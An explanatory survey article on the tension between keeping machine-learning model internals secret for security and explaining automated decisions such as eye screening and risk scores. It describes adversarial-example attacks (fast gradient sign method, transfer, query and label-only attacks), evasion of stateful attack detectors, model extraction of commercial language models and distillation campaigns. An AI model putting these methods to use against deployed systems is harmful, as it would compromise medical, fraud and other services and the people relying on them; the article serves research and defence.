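# Withholding model internals for security and the duty to explain automated decisions

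## Why model internals are withheld and why explanations are owed

Companies that supply machine-learning models (providers) usually keep the models' inner workings secret. A clinic can send a photograph to a commercial model and receive a diagnosis, and a court can receive a risk score, without seeing the model's parameters or design. One reason providers give for this secrecy is security, since a person who can study a model closely can more easily find inputs that fool it. But the people affected by the output, such as patients, defendants and loan applicants, may have a moral claim, and in many cases a legal one, to know why a decision was made. The clinic or court that uses the system (the deployer) also needs some idea of the grounds for its output. How badly these claims conflict with secrecy depends on how much secrecy improves security and how much of the model an explanation has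 to reveal.

### Models, attacks and explanations

A machine-learning model is a large formula that a developer fits to examples. This fitting, called training, sets the model's numbers, or *weights*. The *architecture* is the arrangement of layers and connections that holds them. Together they determine the output for any input. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently if developers train them on different data. As a model processes an input, it also produces intermediate values called *activations*. Anyone who has the weights and architecture can compute *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if a single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, changed slightly. A model's internals are its weights, architecture, gradients and activations. The training data and any added defences are separate secrets, and a provider can publish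 one while hiding another.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual formal definition, in which an altered input x′ counts if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most some small number ε. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. The definition suits photographs better than some other kinds of data. Someone altering malicious software, for instance, can change any amount of the file as long as the program still does its damage and evades the detector.

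A simple example shows why gradients are worth hiding. Suppose a photograph consists of a million brightness values between 0 and 1, and a model computes a score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results. The gradient of this score is the list of weights. Say every weight has size 0.001, half of them positive and half negative. An attacker who knows the signs can raise a value by 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and lower it by 0.01 wherever the weight is negative. Hardly any viewer would notice, but the score rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. If the attacker nudges the values at random instead, the increases and decreases mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. A deep network's gradient also shows which way to change each value, but the attacker has to compute it afresh for each input.

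That thousandfold difference is the intuitive case for secrecy. It assumes, though, that the attacker's only alternative is to guess. Researchers distinguish three levels of access to the *target model*, the deployed model that an attacker wants to fool or copy:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and architecture and computes gradients directly.
- In a query attack, the attacker submits many inputs, watches the answers and works out from them which changes help.
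- In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a *surrogate model*, a stand-in that the attacker does hold, crafts an adversarial example on it with full access, and then submits the result to the target.

Terminology varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classes both query and transfer attacks as "black-box", reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data, and calls everything in between "gray-box". A defence that survives white-box attacks will also survive the weaker ones, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but surviving query attacks does not show that it will hold once the weights leak.

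Two kinds of explanation matter most here. A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output; for a photograph, the scores can be shown as a heat map laid over the image. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a nearby input for which the decision would have been different. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant learns that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. This explains how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without describing the model's internal state. Counterfactual explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, since both come from searching for a small change to the input that changes the output.

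### Five reasons for secrecy

Providers and deployers tend to give several reasons for secrecy at once. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), New York City assigns pupils to schools with a matching algorithm whose workings parents cannot see, and officials have defended the secrecy by citing both trade secrets and the risk of parents gaming the system. It is useful to assess each reason separately, because evidence that weakens one may not affect the others.

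**Resisting attacks.** Hiding a model's internals is supposed to make it harder for an attacker to force a wrong answer. This is a security reason in the ordinary sense, and it is the one the toy case illustrates.

**Preventing copying.** *Model extraction* means building a close copy of a model from its answers or explanations. A related technique, distillation, trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but competitors can also do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which drew over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. More than 13 million of those exchanges went to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company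 redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These campaigns used only the models' outputs, and the weights stayed secret. Anthropic presents the copying as a national security problem, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. The more immediate loss is commercial. A good copy can also help an attacker by serving as a surrogate for the original.

Another security reason to withhold a model's internals is to protect its training data. Attackers can sometimes use a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training set, or to reconstruct parts of that record. Conventional software keeps its design fairly separate from the private data it handles, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) observes that the two are entangled in a learned model. Publishing the weights can therefore expose the data, and even query access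 carries some of the same risk. Withholding internals for this reason mostly protects the patients or customers in the data.

**Stopping people from gaming a rule.** Tax authorities do not publish what triggers an audit because they fear that cheats would avoid those triggers. The same concern applies to any decision rule, even a checklist that involves no machine learning. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that institutions invoke it far too broadly. Their later article sets out four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming. First, the rule must rely on proxies loose enough to be gamed. Second, the disclosure must concern traits that people can change to their advantage. Third, changing them must be worth the effort or expense. Fourth, the change must improve the person's score without making the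 person more deserving of the favourable decision. A borrower who learns that missed payments count and starts paying on time does not meet the fourth condition, because paying on time makes the borrower more deserving of credit. Age and prior criminal record do not meet the second, because nobody can change them. People do sometimes misreport such traits, but that is a matter for verification.

Gaming also weakens the comparison with computer security. Once people know which measure decides an outcome, they optimize for it, and it may stop tracking what it was meant to. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful merely because its full workings are public.

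**Protecting trade secrets.** Withholding model internals keeps competitors from benefiting from someone else's investment for free. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) adds that forced disclosure may hurt small firms more than large ones. Cofone and Strandburg find the argument weakest where a public body builds a system itself or pays for a bespoke one, since the contract price has already covered the cost of innovation. It is stronger for off-the-shelf products. The argument concerns incentives to invest, so proving that hiding a model does nothing against attackers would not affect it.

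People often list the complexity of the models alongside these five obstacles, but it is a different kind of obstacle. A provider could publish every weight of a large network and the defendant or patient would still not understand the decision. Similarly, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* grants that investigators of a serious accident will demand source code, but holds that in many situations it adds little to an explanation. Disclosure and explanation are each possible without the other, so a compromise between keeping models secret and giving reasons is conceivable.

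### What would a model's key be?

Cryptographers debated secrecy long before machine learning. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on its own secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The modern version, known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later summarized this as "The enemy knows the system being used".

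Hall and colleagues concede that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, since the attacker first has to figure that out. They object to obscurity as the main protection because it creates false confidence and keeps away the outsiders who would have found the flaws.

A cipher can be public because its security rests on a secret key. Carlini and colleagues name two properties of such keys that any legitimate secret in a machine-learning defence should generally have. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. In their example of a bad secret, a defender adds one fixed random vector to every output of a network. An attacker who knows what an output would have been without the vector can subtract that from the output returned and recover the vector. Randomness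 that the defender draws afresh for each input is acceptable, provided the defence still works when the attacker knows its distribution.

A model's weights, the obvious candidate for its key, are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. Replacing them means training again, which is expensive for a large model and may mean validating the product again for a medical one. A retrained model may also share many of the old model's mistakes. The weights are hard to keep secret because a useful model has to answer queries, and every answer carries some information about them. The architecture is an even worse candidate, since developers reuse a modest number of well-known designs. Hiding only the gradients is not enough either. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) discusses models whose training had left their gradients uninformative to an attacker. Adversarial examples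 computed on a different model were more effective against them than examples computed on the models themselves.

Some researchers have tried to build defences around a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defence in which the classifier and the defence algorithm are public and only a key is secret, though they did not address an attacker with full white-box access. *Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds a key in an image-recognition network so that adversarial examples made against one copy do not transfer to a copy with a different key. A camera maker could give each bank its own key, but according to the paper, it would be impractical to give every unit of a cheap mass-market camera a separate one.

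Without such a scheme, a deployed model has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and its hidden weights are a form of obscurity. Whether that obscurity is worth having as one layer of defense among several is an empirical question.

### An eye-screening model and a risk score

Diabetes can damage the retina well before the patient notices. A model could examine a photograph of the retina and report whether the patient should see a specialist. The patient has little reason to fool the model, since they could lose their sight after a false all-clear. The plausible attackers are other people: a clinic that profits from unnecessary treatment, a saboteur with access to the images before they reach the model, a rival who wants a copy of the model, or someone trying to learn whose photographs were in the training set. Because an image has a great many adjustable values, classic adversarial examples are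 a real possibility.

The clinician needs to know the reasons for a result to decide whether to rely on it. In a blog post, *Is security through obscurity back?* (2019), the developer of a cancer-detection model recalled that every physician wanted to know why the model had flagged a particular patient. If the retinal model's heat map lit up over a smudge on the lens, the clinician would have grounds to retake the photograph. The patient has an interest in understanding a finding that may lead to treatment, and in knowing enough to ask for a second opinion.

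Suppose a judge deciding on bail or a sentence sees a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend, based on a dozen or so facts such as age, previous convictions and answers given in an interview. The defendant has a strong motive to lower the score but few ways to do it, because the convictions are on file and only the interview leaves some room for coaching. Resistance to adversarial examples is therefore a weak reason for hiding this model, and a provider who wants to keep it secret has to rely on arguments about trade secrets or gaming. The provider and the court also have their own interests, and Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers can use secrecy to cover up bias or poor performance, so decision-makers' claims about gaming and trade secrets deserve scrutiny.

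Wachter and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation can do for an affected person: help them understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. The third is valuable to a loan applicant but of little use to a defendant, who cannot change past convictions. However, a defendant who learns that two fewer convictions would have lowered the score can use that explanation if two of the convictions counted belong to somebody else. To correct that mistake, the defendant needs to know which facts went into the score and what difference they made, but not the model's weights. The judge needs to understand how reliable the score is before relying on it. Contesting the score itself, rather than its inputs, requires more information because the defence has to show that the model is unreliable for people like the defendant.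 Cofone and Strandburg would start with error rates broken down by group, which a court can order a provider to disclose without exposing a trade secret or helping defendants manipulate their scores.

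## How a model is attacked without its weights

Attackers who lack the target's weights rarely have to change pixels at random. They can use the gradient of a surrogate model, estimate the target's gradient from its outputs, or train a copy on those outputs and attack the copy. Each method requires extra work that a white-box attacker can skip.

### Borrowing another model's gradient

The surrogate for a transfer attack can be a model the attacker trains or a public one built for the same task. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to compute a *perturbation*, the small change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial example.

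The simplest way to compute a perturbation is the *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and J is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises with each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε, the most the attacker allows. For a simple linear classifier, no other change within that limit raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

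A deep network's gradient changes as the input moves, so one big step can miss. The iterated version takes many small ones:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the clip function keeps every value within ε of the original. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, give 40 steps as an example and note that, with enough steps, a version of the attack aimed at a specific wrong label almost always gets the model to assign it. This applies to the model that supplied the gradients, which in a transfer attack is the surrogate. The target model may respond differently.

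Suppose a fraud filter multiplies four measurements of a payment by the weights (2, −1, 1, 3), adds up the results and blocks the payment if the total score is above zero. One payment scores 1.0. An attacker who wants to get it below zero can change each measurement by at most 0.25, so they lower the measurements with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight, each by the full 0.25. With the real weights, this lowers the score by 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.75, to −0.75, and the filter lets the payment through.

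| Weights the attacker uses | Changes to the four measurements | Target's new score |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own: (2, −1, 1, 3) | −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.75: payment passes |
| Surrogate: (1, −2, 2, 1) | −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.75: payment passes |
| Surrogate: (1, −2, 2, −1) | −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | 0.75: payment blocked |

An attack based on the surrogate (1, −2, 2, 1) lowers the score as much as one based on the target's real weights, because all four signs match even though every weight is wrong. The surrogate (1, −2, 2, −1) has only one wrong sign, but it is on the target's largest weight. Moving that measurement the wrong way adds 0.75 to the score and cancels most of the effect of the other three changes. If the surrogate had been (1, 2, 2, 1), with the wrong sign on one of the target's small weights, the score would have dropped to −0.25 and the attack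 would have worked.

An attacker mostly needs the correct signs for the gradient values that matter most. Something similar seems to hold for large image classifiers. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for the top 20 to 30% of gradient values was enough for attacks to succeed more than 70% of the time.

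A poor surrogate can also work if the attacker can make bigger changes. With the real weights, any ε above about 0.14 gets the payment through. With the surrogate weights (1, −2, 2, −1), ε must be above 1.0, about seven times as much, and a change of that size may be easy to notice.

### Why perturbations carry over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's force survives the move to another model. They assume a small change whose total (Euclidean) length is at most ε. To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

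ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. A white-box attacker has θ = 0 and a cosine of 1, which is the upper bound. For the fraud filter, the cosine is 0.73 with the good surrogate and 0.24 with the bad one. (The example limits each measurement separately instead of limiting total length, which is why the good surrogate did all of the possible damage there and the bad one a seventh.)

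Hiding the weights can lower the cosine, but it doesn't change the length of the target's gradient, which developers can reduce through training. A model with small gradients is hard to attack even for someone who has its weights.

Demontis and colleagues tested how well attacks built on a surrogate model transfer to a target model, using handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiments, they trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a separate 5,900, without querying the target. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate was better aligned with the target. Simple surrogates also tended to work better than complex ones. A complex model's loss can change a lot with the training sample, so an attack tuned to one version may fail on another.

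This doesn't explain why two separately trained models would have similar gradients. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far test inputs lay from each model's *decision boundaries*, the places where a model switches from one label to another, and how far apart two models' boundaries were in the same direction. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance to either. In one comparison of neural networks trained on digits, crossing the surrogate's boundary took a change of length 1.64 on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from that point. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, widened the gap to 0.63. The attack allowed changes of length 5, so the attacker could go far enough past the surrogate's boundary to cross both.

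A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, collects other explanations, including that different models learn similar functions and that classifiers relying on the same weak features fail in the same way. These seem compatible with the boundary measurements, since two models that learn the same weak features from similar data will have boundaries that are close together and gradients that agree. But transfer is not guaranteed. Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of the digit dataset on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were vulnerable to direct attack. Most of this work is from 2019 or earlier and used small models, but a 2026 review by Radanliev, Santos and Maple, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, still lists similarity of architecture and differences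 in data among the main influences on transfer.

In this route, hiding the weights leaves the attacker less certain that a perturbation will work. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot test the perturbation before using it, and may get only one try. As a partial remedy, Kurakin and colleagues describe crafting one example that fools several surrogates at once, on the theory that it will probably fool another model too. The attacker also needs a decent surrogate. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that a surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's, and that training a surrogate for a complicated task takes a lot of resources. Somebody attacking the eye-screening model would have to find a comparable public model or collect many retinal photographs.

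### Working from the target's answers

If a service returns exact scores, an attacker can work out the model's gradient one weight at a time. If raising the first measurement of the payment by 0.01 moves the score from 1.00 to 1.02, the first weight must be 2. Five queries, one for the original payment and one for each measurement, reveal all four weights, and the attacker can then do the full 1.75 of damage.

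The same procedure on a million-pixel photograph would take a million queries for a single gradient, so practical attacks try random changes instead. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) describe the usual loop in *Dashed Line Defense*. The attacker tracks the *margin*, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. At each step, the attacker tries a random change within the limit ε and keeps it if the margin shrinks. Once the margin is negative, the model has switched to a wrong label. Fu and colleagues ran a strong attack of this type against three image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs that all three had labeled correctly, with ε at 0.05 and at most 2,500 queries per photograph. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.6% and 15.1%, depending on the classifier. An ε of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so the changes are small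 but may be visible.

Many services return only the top label, which makes an attack harder because most small changes leave the label the same and so reveal nothing. Label-only attacks instead measure how far the image is from the decision boundary, where the label changes. The attacker moves the image in a chosen direction until the label changes, then finds the distance to the boundary by repeated halving. Next, the attacker alters the direction slightly and checks whether the boundary is now closer. In one family of these attacks, the direction specifies only whether each pixel value goes up or down. The attacker reverses a block of these choices at a time and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer. The search ends when the boundary is within ε of the original image.

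Lee and colleagues say that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries. An attack by Liu and colleagues needs far fewer. Without using any queries, it first chooses a pattern to suit the frequencies to which image models are sensitive. It then flips signs in blocks that follow the pattern. Against a standard photograph classifier with ε at 0.05, it succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, 92% within 500 and 97.5% within 1,000. HopSkipJump, a well-known attack from 2020, succeeded on 20.5% within 1,000.

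The attack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. With ε at 0.05, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, and successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) had already shown a query attack on Google's service eight years earlier, and the main change since then is that attacks need fewer queries.

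Any wrong label counts as a success in these figures, and a general labelling service has many labels, some with similar meanings. Forcing one particular wrong label is harder, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An eye-screening model that chooses only between "refer" and "do not refer" has no near-synonyms, so fooling it may well take more queries.

### Countermeasures against queries

A provider can return less information, limit how much anyone asks, or look for the traces of an attack.

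Returning less means rounding the scores, adding noise to them or dropping them. Fu and colleagues studied a subtler defence, which keeps the top label but falsifies the margin. Within short intervals, an existing version makes the reported margin rise as the true margin falls, so an attacker who follows the scores moves in the wrong direction. It raised one classifier's accuracy under attack from 1.6% to 73.4%, but accuracy dropped to 22.2% when Fu and colleagues let the attack reverse direction whenever it got stuck. Their own defence breaks the reported margin into many small jumps, so that neither direction is reliable. It kept accuracy at about 61% or better against all four tactics they tried.

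But this defence leaves the labels unchanged, and Fu and colleagues say it makes no difference to a label-only attack. Such attacks can now succeed in tens or hundreds of queries, so a provider that hides or garbles its scores blocks only the more convenient form of attack. The defence also harms honest users, since a clinician who sees only "refer" cannot tell a borderline photograph from a clear one. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, note that computer-vision services do often return scores.

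Rate limits help against an attack that needs 20,000 queries but hardly matter against one that needs 20. They also usually apply per account, so an attacker can make more queries by opening several accounts.

The more ambitious countermeasure looks for the many nearly identical inputs that query attacks send. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed that providers remember past queries and watch for someone building an adversarial example, instead of judging each input alone. In the systems that Feng, Fawaz and colleagues describe in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), the provider reduces each incoming image to a compact fingerprint, compares it with stored fingerprints, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close. Early versions kept a separate store for each account, so an attacker could avoid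 detection by using many accounts. Blacklight, a well-known later system, keeps one store for all accounts. Its developers estimated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker had to wait for the store's daily reset.

That estimate does not hold for attackers who adapt. Feng and colleagues observed that an attacker can learn from every rejection something about which queries the detector treats as too similar. Their attacks used the rejections to work out how different the queries needed to be, which raised success rates against four such systems, including Blacklight, from near 0% to near 100%. Liu and colleagues used an easier method, adding random noise to each query. Blacklight caught their basic attack in roughly three quarters of cases but never caught the version with noise, which succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries.

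Newer detectors look at the whole sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) builds a graph of how queries relate to one another and reports better results than Blacklight against both ordinary and adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues add a check on whether the model's answers influence the next query. They do in an attack, because the attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, but not in an innocent sequence of similar images, such as frames from a security camera. In a mixed stream, the combined detector caught all the attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of innocent ones, compared with 97% and 42% for the best existing detector. It also remained effective against the adaptive strategy from Feng and colleagues.

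Part of the reason is that the fingerprints in this detector depend on random choices that the provider keeps secret. These choices are closer to a proper key than a model's weights are, because the provider can easily replace the choices without retraining anything.

It is unclear whether such a detector would stop the attacks that need the fewest queries. Lee and colleagues tested it mainly on older attacks that send long runs of related queries, and an attack that finishes in 20 queries leaves much less of a pattern to find. False alarms are another problem. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived limits on how many attacks a detector of this general type can catch at a given rate of false alarms. At a 6% rate, a service that handles 1,000 innocent sequences a day would get up to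 60 false alarms. Eye clinics routinely retake blurred photographs, so honest users of the screening model would sometimes look like attackers.

Some protections don't involve queries. Panebianco and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded images, spoiled most adversarial examples from three standard attacks. Only 1% to 15% kept nearly all their effect. An attack they designed to account for compression did better, and for 89% of its examples, compression reduced the model's confidence only to a limited extent. Adversarial training also helps. Within 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on about half of the photographs submitted to an adversarially trained classifier, compared with 97.5% for the standard one. This comparison is rough because the architectures differed. A provider would keep the benefit of adversarial training even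 if the weights leaked.

Withholding the weights forces an attacker who relies on queries to run the search through the provider's own servers, where it costs money and leaves a record. It also shuts out anyone who cannot query the model at all. A clinic with an ordinary subscription can send the eye-screening model 20 versions of the same photograph, while a defendant gets only one interview and one score.

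### Copying the model first

An attacker can also use the queries to build a surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes how to do this from labels alone, without a large dataset. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the attacker starts with about ten images of each digit, has the target label them, and trains a crude copy. The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to find the direction in which its answer for each image changes fastest, makes a new version of the image shifted slightly in that direction, has the target label the new images, and trains again. This concentrates the queries near the decision boundary, where the copy must match the target for perturbations to transfer. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images grow to 6,400 after six rounds.

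Papernot and colleagues then made adversarial examples on their copies and submitted them to models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which misclassified between 84% and 96% of them. This was an important early result, but the targets were easy because the services had trained these models for the researchers' own accounts. The attack also got past several defences that spoil the target's gradients, because the attacker never uses those gradients.

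If a service returns exact scores, copying can be much easier. An attacker could send the fraud filter a payment with all four measurements at zero to find any constant in the formula, then set one measurement at a time to 1 to find its weight. Five queries would give an exact copy. A linear risk score with a dozen factors would take 13, if an attacker could run it on made-up defendants. The systematic study of such attacks goes back to a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and others, which *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites for the definition of model stealing.

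Deep networks are harder to copy exactly. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy, which means doing the task as well as the original, from its fidelity, which means giving the same answers, mistakes included. By 2023, researchers had made near-exact copies of some fairly small networks of a particular type, but none of these methods worked on a commercial language model. An attacker who wants a surrogate doesn't need perfect accuracy or fidelity. As with the fraud filter, the copy only has to correctly indicate which way to change the inputs under attack.

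Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial language models precisely enough to matter. A language model computes a score for each possible next word or word fragment. There may be 32,000 of these scores, but the last layer calculates them all from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 4,096 long. The length of this shorter list is the model's *width*. Once an attacker has collected more lists of scores than the width, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives the width, and a standard matrix decomposition then gives the layer's weights, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

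The services returned only the top few scores, but they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen words, so with enough requests the researchers could reconstruct the full list. They extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

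This breached the model's secrecy only narrowly, because the last layer is a small part of the model. Without the layers below it, an attacker cannot compute gradients for the input. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that other researchers have extracted different fragments, such as the procedure a service uses to choose words from the scores, but these do not give an attacker the full weights either.

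Companies are now fighting over a different kind of copying, called distillation. In the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026, the alleged copiers wanted the model's abilities and did not need its weights. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which suggests why per-account limits do little against a well-funded copier. Radanliev and colleagues, whose review includes recent tests of attacks on language models' safeguards, conclude that no single defence protects every layer of a system that acts on its own.

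Hiding a model's weights makes copying it slow, expensive and approximate, but does not prevent it. Building a copy takes more work at the start than attacking the model directly with queries. Kurakin and colleagues point out that direct queries may be the better choice for an attacker who needs only a few adversarial examples, whereas a copy is worth building for many. A saboteur therefore has little reason to build a copy to alter one retinal photograph, but has a reason to build one if he plans to alter thousands. Once the copy exists, the provider can neither revoke it nor see what the attacker computes on it.

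## How much protection hidden weights, architecture and training data give

Unless a provider has trained a model to resist attack, someone who holds its weights can nearly always find a small change to an input that fools it. Hiding the weights protects the model to the extent that the same person would succeed less often without them. Several research groups have measured this difference by building attacks on surrogate models and trying them on the target. The surrogates ranged from a compressed copy of the target to an unrelated network trained on other images.

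### Retinas, chest X-rays and tissue

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues trained classifiers for three medical tasks, one of which is close to the eye-screening example. They used public collections of 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue. They attacked each classifier with adversarial examples crafted on a surrogate, without querying the target. Each pixel value could change by at most 1% of the brightness range. The changes were almost invisible on the retinal and tissue images and faintly visible on the X-rays. When the researchers shuffled the changes to random positions, which kept the amount of noise but destroyed the pattern, the classifiers did almost as well as on clean images.

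The surrogate could differ from the target in architecture, training images and starting weights. The architectures were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, both widely used. The training images came either from the same half of the collection as the target's or from the other half. For starting weights, developers of medical models often use ones already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million everyday photographs, and then continue training on medical images. This is called *pre-training*. The alternative, *random initialization*, starts with random numbers.

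The results are AUCs, which for the retinal model means the chance that it scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A model with an AUC of 0 ranks every diseased eye below every healthy one.

| Target | Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
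| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained, other architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pre-trained | Random start, other architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random start | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start | Random start, same architecture and images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start | Random start, same architecture, separate images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
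| Random start | Random start, other architecture, fewer and separate images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In attacks on the pre-trained retinal model, using a pre-trained surrogate mattered more than matching the architecture. A pre-trained surrogate with the wrong architecture still ruined the model's performance, whereas a randomly initialized surrogate with the right architecture only reduced its AUC to 0.80. Someone attacking such a model mainly has to guess that the provider used pre-training. This is easy to guess because pre-training raised the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.94, and a competitive product probably needs that improvement.

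By contrast, pre-training did not make the tissue classifiers more accurate, and attacks transferred less well between pre-trained models than between randomly initialized ones when the target and surrogate shared an architecture. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a model that gains a lot from pre-training also keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet, and so has more in common with other pre-trained models. The X-ray results fall in between, which fits this explanation, but three tasks are limited evidence for it.

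The target was also better protected when the surrogate was trained on different images. For randomly initialized retinal models, training the surrogate on the other half of the same collection raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56, and also halving the number of images the surrogate was trained on raised it to 0.75. Photographs from another hospital's cameras and patients would presumably differ more than two random halves of one collection do.

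Keeping the training images private did not protect the pre-trained retinal model. In a further experiment, the target was trained on only about 3,900 images and the surrogate on about 39,000 separate ones. The pre-trained target fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the pre-trained surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it had the other one. The randomly initialized target fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was too poor a model to use for screening patients. A randomly initialized classifier for the tissue task is a fairer example of successful secrecy. Trained on a small separate set, it scored 0.81 without an attack and 0.78 or 0.79 with one.

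Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical medical systems to withhold the architecture, the starting weights, the names of any public datasets they used, and details of the patients, scanners and protocols behind the training data. They still recommend publishing the methods, procedures and datasets used for evaluation, because withholding these makes it harder to ensure that the system is safe and works as well as it should. They also suggest using custom architectures and random initialization in addition to explicit defences, as long as performance does not suffer much.

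Some of this advice has much larger drawbacks than the rest. Leaving the architecture's name out of a brochure has none, while giving up pre-training lowered the retinal model's AUC by 0.08. Withholding details of the training data deprives clinics of much of the information they would want when judging whether the model suits their own patients and cameras. A good description of the evaluation data partly meets that need, so the advice to provide one is especially important for anyone who is owed an explanation.

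In a newer experiment on the same kind of standard network, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025, *LatAtk*) confined the perturbation to the diseased area of an image and aimed it at the features the surrogate relied on most. They found those features with a heat map of the sort that clinicians get as an explanation. The heat map came from the surrogate, so the attacker needed no explanations from the target. The attack succeeded on about 90% of retinal photographs on average, whether the models sorted them into five grades or two, but on only 37% of skin images sorted into benign and malignant.

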